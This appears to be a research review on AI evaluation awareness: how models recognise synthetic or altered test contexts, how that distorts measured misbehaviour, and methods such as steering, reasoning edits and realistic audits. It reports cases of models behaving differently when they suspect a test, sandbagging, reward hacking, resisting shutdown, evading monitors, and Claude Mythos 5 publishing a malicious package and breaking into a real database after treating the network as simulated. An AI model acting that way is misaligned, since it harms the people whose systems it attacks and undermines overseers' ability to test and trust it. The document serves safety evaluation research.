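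When asked directly, Opus 4.5 classified 88% of these histories as not its own. The researchers had no transcripts of Opus itself misbehaving so badly, so they could not measure a false-alarm rate. A model that classified every transcript of such misbehaviour as not its own would score just as high.

Harmless transcripts allow a proper comparison. Six models fixed software bugs, carried out office tasks and chatted with simulated users, and each then judged whether it had written the assistant's side of a transcript. With the basic question, Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 80.0% on the bug fixes but only 52.3% on the chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41.0% on the bug fixes and 74.0% on the chats. Letting Opus reason first had helped a lot with preferences, but here it lowered the score on the bug fixes to 52.2%. The task was also easier for the Claude models than it seems, because none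 of them had to tell its own transcripts from those of other Claude models.

Even the high scores are hard to interpret, partly because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim a bug fix as their own if it had worked. Gemini claimed a fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." This bias towards successful fixes resembles the self-recognition tests in which models chose whichever answer they thought best.

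The other confound was a fault in the evaluation tool, which attached hidden tags full of encoded data to GPT-5.2's messages when the researchers reloaded saved transcripts. The tags didn't appear in the tool's viewer, but the models received them, and Opus cited them as evidence that the text wasn't its own. The tags raised Opus's attribution rate from 10% to 34% on the chats and lowered it from 51% to 43% on the bug fixes. Anyone who replays old transcripts could have a similar fault and would find it only by checking the raw request to the model.

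For a more even comparison, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, with one assistant turn replaced in each. Opus 4.6 was best at rating which turns were replacements, with an AUROC of 0.80. Three GPT models scored below 0.5, meaning that they tended to rate the original turns as more suspicious than the replacements. Which model had written the replacement made little difference. Since the original turns came from public datasets rather than the models under test, the experiment measures whether a model can detect a change of author and provides little evidence about whether it can recognise its own writing.

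When the models only had to continue these conversations, fewer than 1% of their replies mentioned tampering. In one conversation about Holocaust denial, the researchers had replaced a turn with an unrelated passage about a programming tool. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 100% probability that the passage had been inserted, but otherwise it continued as if the passage weren't there.

Four of the researchers had reached much the same view in *Prefill awareness*, a March 2026 post by Africa, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. They called the ability inconsistent across models and datasets, shallow and rarely spontaneous, though they singled out recent Claude models. The later paper adds controls and many more measurements, but it isn't independent confirmation because the teams overlap.

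### What an insertion does to a test result

A model that notices an inserted turn in its history isn't necessarily being tested. Users with API access can prefill a model's replies, and attackers do so to get around the model's training. A history can also include replies from several models without anyone having forged them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5 treated some tasks in an agent benchmark as dangerous biology or cybersecurity and handed them to Claude Opus 4.8 midway, with the switch recorded in a separate log and not in the response. If such switches are common in real use, a turn the model didn't write is weak evidence of a test. Regenerating the last turn of a real conversation can also leave a model with earlier replies that a different model wrote.

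If the model does infer that it is being tested, the test could misjudge its safety in either direction. The model may drop a plan it would otherwise have pursued, which makes it look safer than it is. It may also carry on because it regards the history as fiction or as somebody else's responsibility, which makes it look less safe than it is. Opus went along with 28% of the inserted openings even though it could identify them as text it hadn't written, but these were about topics such as gardens and bed sheets, where going along does no harm.

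A model can also resist a prefill without detecting it, which creates a different problem for evaluators. They use prefills to reach states that a model rarely enters by itself, such as being halfway through installing a backdoor. An agent that got there through its own decisions would have activations that led up to the backdoor, and Lindsey's experiment suggests that models use such activations when judging whether they intended an output. An agent given a prefilled history lacks those activations. It may back out because it was never inclined to install the backdoor, and its behaviour would then reveal little about an agent that was.

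## How recognition distorts a self-written dataset

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. To measure that effect, researchers need to change the model's suspicion that it is being tested while keeping the scenario the same. Some have done this by steering the model's activations, others by editing its reasoning. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is not enough, because the most contrived scenarios may be both the easiest to recognise and the easiest to refuse.

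### Turning suspicion down

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations or subtracting one, as Ackerman and Panickssery did. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers collected 14 vectors that seemed related to evaluation awareness. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many patterns called features. The other four were differences between the model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario. The researchers then subtracted each vector at every token while the model worked through scenarios that tempted it to misbehave.

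| Scenarios | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, steered (highest rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic temptations, such as deleting evidence | Over 80% | 0% | 8% to 9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the synthetic temptations, subtracting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention a test less often. Misbehaviour rose less consistently, and for most vectors it stayed at 0% or between 1% and 5%. Subtracting ten random features of the same size reduced mentions of a test less and never led to misbehaviour, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model. In the sabotage scenarios, a few percent means only one or a few of the 50 runs.

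One of the 14 vectors, which the researchers labelled "machine-generated text", bears directly on self-written contexts. In one set of blackmail scenarios, it grew more during post-training than any other feature. Subtracting it also made the model mention tests less often, so text that looks machine-made seems to contribute to the model's suspicion that it is being tested. However, the feature also responds to boilerplate and nonsense, and the word it promotes most clearly is "lorem", from the usual placeholder text, so it may respond only weakly to fluent text such as a customer complaint.

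In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the steered model complied with harmful instructions and followed leading scenarios, but it didn't start pursuing goals of its own. The digest *Evaluation Awareness* describes a similar pattern for Claude Mythos Preview, where steering against suspicion increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. If so, a model could behave better in tests than elsewhere without trying to deceive the testers, and the results would still be misleading.

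### How far to trust steering

Steering that is too weak has no effect, and steering that is too strong produces garbled text. Anthropic chose the strengths by trial and error and excluded the garbled transcripts, but the remaining ones may come from a slightly impaired model. In one scenario, the steered model finished its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, whereas the unsteered model usually discusses such decisions when it misbehaves. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. In the same scenario, the unsteered model had refused to delete the files and had not mentioned a test, which hints that it suspected one without saying so.

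Steering one behaviour can also change others, so steering with a vector for suspicion might also affect the model's ethics. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because its vectors don't seem to respond to good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures such side effects by gradually steering harder along one direction and recording how much every other behaviour changes. It also found directions that don't reliably change even the behaviour they are meant to control.

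A check without steering found a much smaller effect. Anthropic ran an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each of the 100 temptations. In runs where the model didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features that had drawn the researchers' attention during training predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Either suspicion explains little of the variation in misbehaviour between runs, or these features measure suspicion poorly.

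### Models that react the other way

Suspicion doesn't always make a model behave better. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, trained a probe on passages in which three open models reasoned that they might be in a test. They then edited each model's weights to strengthen or weaken that pattern. The models received 150 harmful requests, such as forging an academic transcript, and the researchers counted how often each model used the tool that would produce the document. These are the rates when the request named a real institution:

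| Model | Unedited | Less suspicious | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.3% | 27.5% |

Only Qwen3 clearly behaved worse when it was less suspicious. QwQ behaved better, and Distill-Qwen improved slightly, by about four requests. Increasing suspicion made QwQ and Distill-Qwen much more willing to do harm.

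The likely reason is that the edit changed two beliefs at once. On a separate set of requests, it changed how often QwQ's reasoning mentioned being tested and how often it treated the situation as hypothetical. Editing in one direction lowered the hypothetical rate from 32.0% to 7.3%, and editing in the other raised it to 71.2%. A model has a reason to refuse if it thinks somebody is grading its ethics, but a reason to help if it thinks nobody will use the transcript. Even unedited, QwQ complied with 69.7% of the requests when the institution was obviously invented, such as "Test University".

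Several experiments found little or no effect. On two other collections of harmful requests, Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change in compliance, though they suspect that the judge overlooked partial compliance. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. They counted a model as showing self-preservation if, given the same figures, it opposed the switch when playing the existing system but supported it when playing the replacement. Suppressing test awareness didn't increase self-preservation in either of the two models they steered. The rate for Qwen3-30B-Thinking fell from 33.2% to 22.4% with one steering direction and to 27.0% with another. But the original rate had a standard deviation of 14 points between runs, so the experiment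 could easily have missed a moderate effect. A failure to recognise tests probably doesn't explain the modest effects that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 5, because the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use.

A null result may also mean that the steering was too weak. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used a model built to print a marker whenever it detects a test. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero on every dataset, while steering with vectors had less effect. Telling the model that it was in deployment also had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated. However, Heidari and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hua and colleagues in which steering did weaken a model's test-specific behaviour and made its outputs more like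 those in deployment.

### Editing the model's reasoning

OpenAI and Apollo Research edited what a model had written instead of changing its activations. For Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they placed OpenAI's o3 in situations where covert actions, such as lying or sabotaging work, would help it reach a goal. Marius Hobbhahn explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that when the researchers removed reasoning in which o3 considered that it might be in an evaluation, covert actions became more common. Covert actions became less common when they inserted such reasoning from other transcripts into runs that had none.

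Editing o3's reasoning gives more direct evidence than steering because the edits change little besides the idea of a test. The inserted text is still a prefill, though, so o3 may have treated it differently from reasoning it generated itself. The edits also didn't eliminate the difference in behaviour. Hobbhahn suggests that o3 may weigh many other considerations, or that deleting the visible suspicion doesn't remove all of it.

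In the same study, training against covert actions reduced them in o3 from 13% to 0.4%, while the share of samples in which o3 mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Apollo Research warns that recognition may account for part of the improvement. The increase in these mentions could explain at most 2.2 points of the 12.6-point drop, and only if every additional sample with a mention would otherwise have contained a covert action. Recognition that o3 didn't mention could explain more, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

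### Taking a real system for a simulation

A model can also behave worse because it believes nothing around it is real. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

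Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the network was real. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each tool output from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated about 1% as real. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the rest.

It is less clear whether Mythos 5 believed its own explanation, and the simulation may have been partly an excuse. Anthropic said in July that the attacks appeared to result from a mistaken belief, but later decided that what the models had written didn't support so strong a claim. In one experiment, researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan and added evidence that the network was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose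 from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by that route only when told explicitly that it had reached a live host on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

Different beliefs mattered in two of the other models. An internal research model had stopped its attack after it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of runs. It stopped in 100% of runs when its reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real, 14% with a neutral statement and 0% with a statement that the situation was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 described its target as real but assumed that the exercise authorised the attack. Evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it acted against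 the target (from 69% to 67%), but a banner forbidding access reduced this to 23%.

Anthropic later rebuilt the PyPI scenario as a simulation with an automated auditor. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run the model treated the scene as fake in some way, this time correctly. Anthropic notes that messages from supposed humans may have revealed the simulation because a language model wrote them. Some of these failures may therefore have happened only because the models recognised a synthetic context, which is the reverse of the usual worry about self-written tests.

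*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that models might also misbehave because they think that is what researchers want to see. In GPT-OSS-20B, strengthening features related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. This links sycophancy to evaluation awareness, but a model could have both without misbehaving to please anyone.

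### What happens to the numbers

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the self-written contexts it takes for real and in 2% of those it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 60% of them. If $q$ is the share it recognises, and $b_U$ and $b_R$ are its rates of misbehaviour in unrecognised and recognised contexts, the measured rate is

$$m=(1-q)\,b_U+q\,b_R=0.4\times 10\%+0.6\times 2\%=5.2\%$$

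The numbers are invented, but they show where the hits come from. In a set of 1,000 contexts:

| | Contexts | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised | 400 | 40 |
| Recognised | 600 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 52 |

Of the 52 hits, 40 (77%) come from contexts the model did not recognise. If it had recognised none of the contexts, there would have been 100 hits, so recognition lowered the count by 48.

If a model treats recognised tests as harmless fiction, the measured rate is too high instead of too low. If it misbehaves in 30% of recognised contexts and everything else stays the same, the measured rate is 22%, and 82% of the hits come from contexts it recognised. A model that sometimes reacts one way and sometimes the other could produce roughly the right rate by accident.

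The example assumes that the two groups of contexts are equally tempting. If the model mainly recognises the far-fetched ones, some of the gap between 10% and 2% is not due to recognition.

### Searching for failures

Recognition does the least harm to a researcher who only wants examples of misbehaviour. If the coding agent inserts a backdoor, the researcher can study it whatever the agent thought of the customer. Keeping only the contexts that produced misbehaviour also improves the dataset, by raising the share of unrecognised contexts from 40% to 77%.

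If recognition is random, the researcher can make up for the hidden failures by using more contexts. In the example, collecting 100 hits would take about 1,920 contexts instead of 1,000. But if the model recognises a whole class of scenarios, such as every one in which a customer asks it to bypass a code review, its failures there would stay hidden however many versions it wrote. A search that finds no failures is therefore much weaker evidence than one that finds some.

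Hits from a model that took the scene for fiction may not predict what it does when it knows that the customer is real. They are still worth keeping, because Mythos 5 used the same reasoning on the real internet. To check whether the misbehaviour persists, a researcher can rerun such a context with an explicit statement that the systems are real, as Anthropic did. Subtle hints of realism may not be enough, since Mythos 5 acknowledged them and mostly continued.

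### Measuring how often a model misbehaves

A measured rate is biased even if every hit is genuine. In the example, the measured rate of 5.2% is about half the 10% rate in unrecognised contexts. The rate in deployment would be somewhat below 10%, because models also mistake real sessions for tests. If the model did so in 14% of sessions, as in the earlier illustration of false alarms, its rate of misbehaviour across all real sessions would be about 8.9%.

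Dropping the runs in which the model mentions a test fixes the distortion only if the model mentions every test it recognises, as Anthropic points out in the Sonnet 4.5 card. Suppose the model mentions a test in half of the 600 recognised contexts. Dropping those 300 leaves 700 contexts with 46 hits, a rate of 6.6%, which is closer to the true rate but still too low. Dropping runs this way also removes the scenarios that were easiest to recognise, which may be the ones with the highest stakes.

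Comparisons can go wrong too. If a new version of the model misbehaves exactly as before but recognises 90% of the contexts instead of 60%, the measured rate falls from 5.2% to 2.8%, and the developer sees an improvement that isn't there. Two different models can come out in the wrong order. One that misbehaves in 7% of unrecognised contexts and recognises only 20% of them would score 6.0%, worse than the original model's 5.2%, although it is the safer of the two in real use. (This keeps the 2% rate for recognised contexts.)

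Developers and evaluators have already withheld results for this reason. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, does not give full results for a set of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often said it was being tested, and because the set consisted of many variants of three scenarios, Anthropic expected that it also recognised the variants where it didn't say so. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* extends the concern to policy, because governments use evaluations to assess risk.

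### Training on the contexts

A developer who trains the model on better responses to the 52 hits wants it to behave well everywhere. But the data would fit equally well if the model learned to behave well only in contexts like these. If the contexts share a recognisable style or plot, this narrower behaviour may be easier to learn. The backdoor would then disappear from every later self-written test but remain in deployment.

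The filter gives some protection, because the model failed to recognise most of the contexts that produced hits. That protection may not last, since training could teach the model what the contexts have in common. Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to prevent something similar by leaving examples that mentioned evaluation out of an early stage of o3's training. According to Hobbhahn, awareness still rose as training went on.

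The Sonnet 4.5 results loosely fit the concern. The synthetic temptations closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of them, and suppressing suspicion in Sonnet 4.5 raised its rate by up to 8 or 9 percentage points. On the research sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, but suppressing suspicion in Sonnet 4.5 raised its rate by only a few points. The improvement from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to have depended more on recognition when the test looked more like the training data. But this compares only two sets of scenarios, uses the most effective vector for each, and assumes that steering removed suspicion equally well in both.

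An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more than the final version under the same steering, so training had also improved the model's behaviour in ways that didn't depend on recognising a test.

Training in simulations may also teach a model that its surroundings are usually fake. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, Anthropic found the model taking reckless or dishonest actions and justifying them on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. One involved paying with a colleague's credit card. The model was right that the sites were simulated, but it could learn a habit that becomes dangerous when it mistakes a real site for a simulated one.

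Other synthetic training seems to help. Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 on more environments designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks in which only accepting failure earned a reward. A judge scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, and this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic measured this in simulated scenarios too, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement would carry over to a real network.

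### Training a classifier

Developers can also use the collection to train a classifier to detect misbehaviour in deployment. This can go wrong even if the model under test recognises nothing. Suppose the harmful examples are 1,000 transcripts in which the agent inserts a backdoor into a self-written repository, and the harmless ones are 1,000 real coding sessions. A classifier can separate them almost perfectly by learning to recognise the model's prose in the customer's messages. Devbunova's first probe similarly relied on the format of benchmark questions.

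Such a classifier would score very well on held-out examples from the same two sources. But in deployment it would miss a backdoor that followed a human complaint, and it would flag harmless sessions whose messages a model had polished.

The remedy is to make the two groups alike in everything except the behaviour. The same model should also write harmless contexts, ideally close variants of the harmful ones, and the training data should include real contexts that contain misbehaviour, if any exist. The most informative test cases are machine-written contexts with good behaviour and human-written contexts with bad behaviour, because they expose a shortcut. The second kind is hard to obtain, since people usually elicit bad contexts from a model because nobody has seen real ones. Real sessions with backdoors planted by hand would be a rough substitute.

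A model's remarks about being in a simulation can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran a prompted monitor for sabotage and extreme recklessness on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A monitor trained on self-written transcripts full of remarks about tests might learn not to flag actions that follow such remarks.

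### Weak tests by accident and on purpose

So far the model that writes the contexts has been trying to write them well, and any clues its style gives about the test are unintentional. A model could also write weak tests deliberately, by giving the customer an unconvincing story, leaving out the detail that would trigger the backdoor, or adding a phrase that it expects to recognise later. This would be a form of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability.

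Models have some of the skills this would take. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic describes asking the model to imitate a weaker one on coding tasks without alerting a monitor. Sonnet 4.5 lowered its performance by more than a third without arousing significantly more suspicion when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning, but did no better than earlier models when the monitor could. In another test, the model had to perform a forbidden action at least once, but rarely enough to escape a check of 10% of its outputs. It usually failed, and no model succeeded in simulated deployments of more than 1,000 runs. Writing weak tests may be easier in one respect, because it doesn't require such precise timing. The researchers told the model to deceive in both experiments, so they measured its ability to deceive, not its inclination.

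There is little evidence that models do this unprompted. Anthropic found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that changed during Sonnet 4.5's training, though it calls these experiments far from conclusive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the company's internal use found no sandbagging and no long-term strategic deception. It also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected, which makes the monitoring result less reassuring for that model.

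The closest case is GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research, since writing contexts that expose a model's failures is also safety research. OpenAI thinks the likely cause was excessive caution. If so, a model might also write weak tests out of reluctance, without any plan to protect itself.

Researchers can partly separate these causes. If a model's contexts fail because of their style, having people reword them should produce more hits. If the temptations are weak, rewording won't help, but contexts that another model writes from the same request may work. Neither result shows whether the first model was unwilling or just bad at the job. To test this, researchers could ask it to write contexts for its own failures and for another model's, then run both sets on the same targets. If a skilled writer's contexts are weak only when it believes it is the target, that would suggest unwillingness.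 Blandfort and Pawar found that models have a flattering picture of themselves, however, so some of the gap could still be unintentional.

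## Making synthetic contexts harder to recognise

A model that writes a whole test context has to invent the instructions, the tools, the code and the customer, and any of these can reveal that the context is a test. Some researchers have replaced some of these invented parts with material from real use. Others have had the model write everything and then had a model check and revise the result.

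### Measuring realism in pairs

Comparing these remedies requires a measure that doesn't depend on the target saying it suspects a test. Having a judge rate one transcript at a time works poorly, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) instead used the realism win rate, as in the sycophancy audits. They paired each audit with 25 or 30 real transcripts and counted how often the judge picked the audit as the real one.

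If the judge in effect gives each transcript a score and compares the two, the win rate equals 1 minus the AUROC. It also gives a rough idea of how much evidence an audit contains. Suppose the scores of audits and real transcripts follow normal distributions with the same spread, $d$ standard deviations apart. Then the win rate $w$ and the likelihood ratio for a typical audit are

$$w=\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),\qquad L=e^{d^2/2}$$

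where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. At a win rate of 4.6%, a typical audit favours a test by about 17 to 1. At 32.8% it does so by only 1.2 to 1. A reader that starts from a 1% probability of a test would go to 15% in the first case and stay near 1% in the second.

A good test can still score well below 50%, because models also distrust some real conversations. When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with one another, Sonnet 4.5 rated coding sessions the most realistic and chats with harmful requests the least. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. It is therefore fairer to compare the score of a test about a harmful request with that of a real conversation about a similar request, but few researchers have many such conversations. The suspicion seems to come mostly from asking models to judge realism. When Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku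 4.5 answered the opening messages of real harmful chats, they said they suspected a test only about 1% of the time.

### Real prompts, tools and code

Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor a directory of system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real use, with an index and tips. The auditor could search it and copy or adapt what it found.

They tried this on five scenarios about reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating. The target had to fix a real bug, but one of the tests contained a condition that no fix could satisfy, and the user had asked it not to change the tests. Sonnet 4.5 was auditor, target and judge, so the same model wrote the contexts and was tested on them. Across 50 audits per method, the average win rate rose from 4.6% with standard Petri to 32.8% with the real materials. Using the real prompts and tools without the codebases also raised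 it substantially.

The judge's reasoning gives some idea of which signs of a test the materials removed. In one scenario, the judge complained much less often that the audit was "too clean", and less often about unrealistic users and artificial pressure. It complained slightly more about inconsistent tool results, probably because the auditor had to keep track of a larger and messier project. When the directory contained nothing similar to the scenario, realism fell a little and the auditor more often went back to inventing code.

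Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the realistic audits as in the others. Perhaps its suspicion had never affected how often it cheated, or perhaps the audits were still too recognisable to make a difference. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure where it is, in which case a move from 4.6% to 32.8% may have no effect. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the margins of error were large.

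They also checked whether a judge reacts to its own writing on the assistant's side. Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each judged ten audits of Sonnet and ten of DeepSeek. The two judges differed greatly in skill, but neither judge's results differed notably between the two targets.

### When the task gives the test away

Real materials barely helped in a scenario about resisting shutdown. In the original version, Claude Sonnet 4 worked through a queue of small coding tasks with administrator access. It then received an alert that a new model would replace it, and it could edit the shutdown script. Even with real materials, the scenario's win rate was near 0% against a mixed set of coding sessions and unusual or harmful chats.

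Kissane and colleagues then rewrote the task. The target now built complicated research software in several stages, and the alert appeared at the end of an ordinary tool result after the target had made progress. This change alone raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%. The rewritten task keeps the premise that somebody leaves a model able to edit its own shutdown script and then warns it.

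In single-message sycophancy tests, giving the auditor a file of real user messages as examples barely made its own messages more convincing. Base models trained to write user messages did much better on wording in later sycophancy audits.

### Filters and repeated revision

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter. A second model scores each of the auditor's actions against written instructions about realism, and sends an action back for revision if the score is too low. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, the filter is off by default and, when on, requires a score of at least 0.6. It can catch a fake-looking file or a stilted message, but is less suited to catching an implausible sequence of individually plausible steps. In the reward-hacking audits, it helped less than using real materials did.

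*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses more computation on every step of the audit. The auditor writes four drafts of its next action. A copy of the target criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy judges whether the revision looks more like real use than the previous version. After two rounds of criticism and revision, the four surviving versions go through a knockout tournament, and the audit continues with the winner.

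Ahlqvist and colleagues also built a tool that runs the target inside its real harness, the program that supplies a coding agent with its instructions and tools, such as Claude Code. The tool intercepts the harness's requests, so the auditor still invents the user and the tool results. The target also served as judge in these realism win rates:

| Target | Standard audits | With revision | Coding audits | Coding audits in a real harness |
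|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, and combining them in the coding audits helped more, but most of these models still identified the audit more than nine times out of ten. The gains from the real harness were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Revision reduced how often targets voiced suspicion, while the harness left it about the same.

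Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the audits in the table, and it was easier to fool than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. In a separate experiment, Opus 4.7 wrote the standard audits, and Sonnet 4.6 mistook them for real in 12% of pairs, compared with 10% for its own. The two experiments differed in other ways, including a few of the scenarios, and Opus 4.7 may write better audits. Still, having written the audits seems to have helped Sonnet little in recognising them. The judge's capability mattered far more. Opus 4.7's audits fooled the small Haiku 4.5 in 66% of pairs and Opus 4.7 itself in 3%.

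Revising an audit for realism also pulls it away from its purpose, because a simulated customer looks least suspicious when asking for something harmless. On a scale from 0 to 1, the audits' adherence to their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5. The scores fell because GPT-5.5's criticism took the test's goal into account in only about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The gains in realism remained in the scenarios that kept to their purpose.

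The revised audits brought out different failures as well. Standard audits tended to make the harm obvious, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the revised ones, a plausible colleague introduced the harmful step during routine work, and Sonnet more often went along, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the revised audits, mainly because they no longer provoked it into drastic acts such as emailing a regulator. These changes in behaviour don't isolate the effect of suspicion, because the revisions also altered the temptation to misbehave.

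For a researcher who only wants examples of misbehaviour, extra attempts may be a better use of computation than revision. Ahlqvist and colleagues let the standard auditor run for 235 turns over several branches, which took a similar amount of computation to revision. The worst branches contained more concerning behaviour than the revised audits did. But when they picked the most realistic branch for Sonnet 4.6, that branch had a win rate of only 18%, compared with 28% for revised audits of the same scenarios.

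Another experiment removed the suspicious task. The auditor received the first user message of a real coding session and simulated the rest, and the judge compared the simulation with the original. With either method alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still mistook the simulation for the real session in fewer than 20% of pairs. This qualifies the earlier result in which Souly and colleagues' best judge identified repeated sessions only 62% of the time. The newer judges are more capable and the simulations also differed, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the difference.

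### Continuing a real session

A researcher can also keep the beginning of a real session and have the auditor write only what comes next. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 public Claude Code sessions and had a model choose a natural place to cut each one for the given scenario. The auditor, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then simulated the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges. In one scenario, the file the agent had to edit was write-protected. In another, the agent's login failed while a colleague's credentials were in a nearby file.

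On 90 of these audits, the win rate was 0.42. The real sessions they continued scored 0.43 against the same collection, and audits the auditor wrote from scratch scored 0.29. The choice of session accounted for 92% of the variation in an audit's win rate, while the target and the scenario accounted for almost none. Across all 900 audits, none of the three targets stated outright that it was in a test, though in five audits the target was unsure. Kimi K3 remarked that an invented identifier looked like a "fake mocked value".

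The near tie with real sessions is less impressive than it looks. DeepSeek V4 Flash was both auditor and judge, and it seems to be a lenient judge, since it mistook audits written from scratch for real sessions in 29% of comparisons, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did so in 2% or fewer in a similar coding setting. The judge also read the real beginning together with the invented end, so the real text may have made flaws in the invented part harder to notice. Every session also began with replies by Claude, though none of the targets was a Claude model. Lim and Neo point out that a target might notice this, but they didn't measure whether any did.

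Realism had a drawback here too, as the auditor often failed to present the agent with the temptation. In many of the runs about credentials, the agent never came across any. Other scenarios worked well. After Lim and Neo added a written rule against changing protected files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped getting around the protection, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 sessions.

### Regenerating the last reply

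OpenAI goes further by using only real user messages. Williams, Raymond and Carroll described its production evaluations in December 2025. In 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the approach on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They removed everything after a user's message in each conversation and had a new model write the next reply. Graders then searched the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, the same graders measured how often each kind occurred in real use, so the researchers could check their forecasts.

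GPT-5.2 could hardly tell the simulated conversations from real traffic. When asked, it classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. In this comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had also written the earlier replies. A new model usually has to continue from its predecessor's replies, and Li and colleagues found that the original writer's influence persists even after another model regenerates several turns.

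Williams and colleagues have some evidence that measured misbehaviour rates depend little on which model began the conversation. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations begun by GPT-5.2 and conversations it had begun itself. The rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most, and changes in what users asked for may explain part of that difference.

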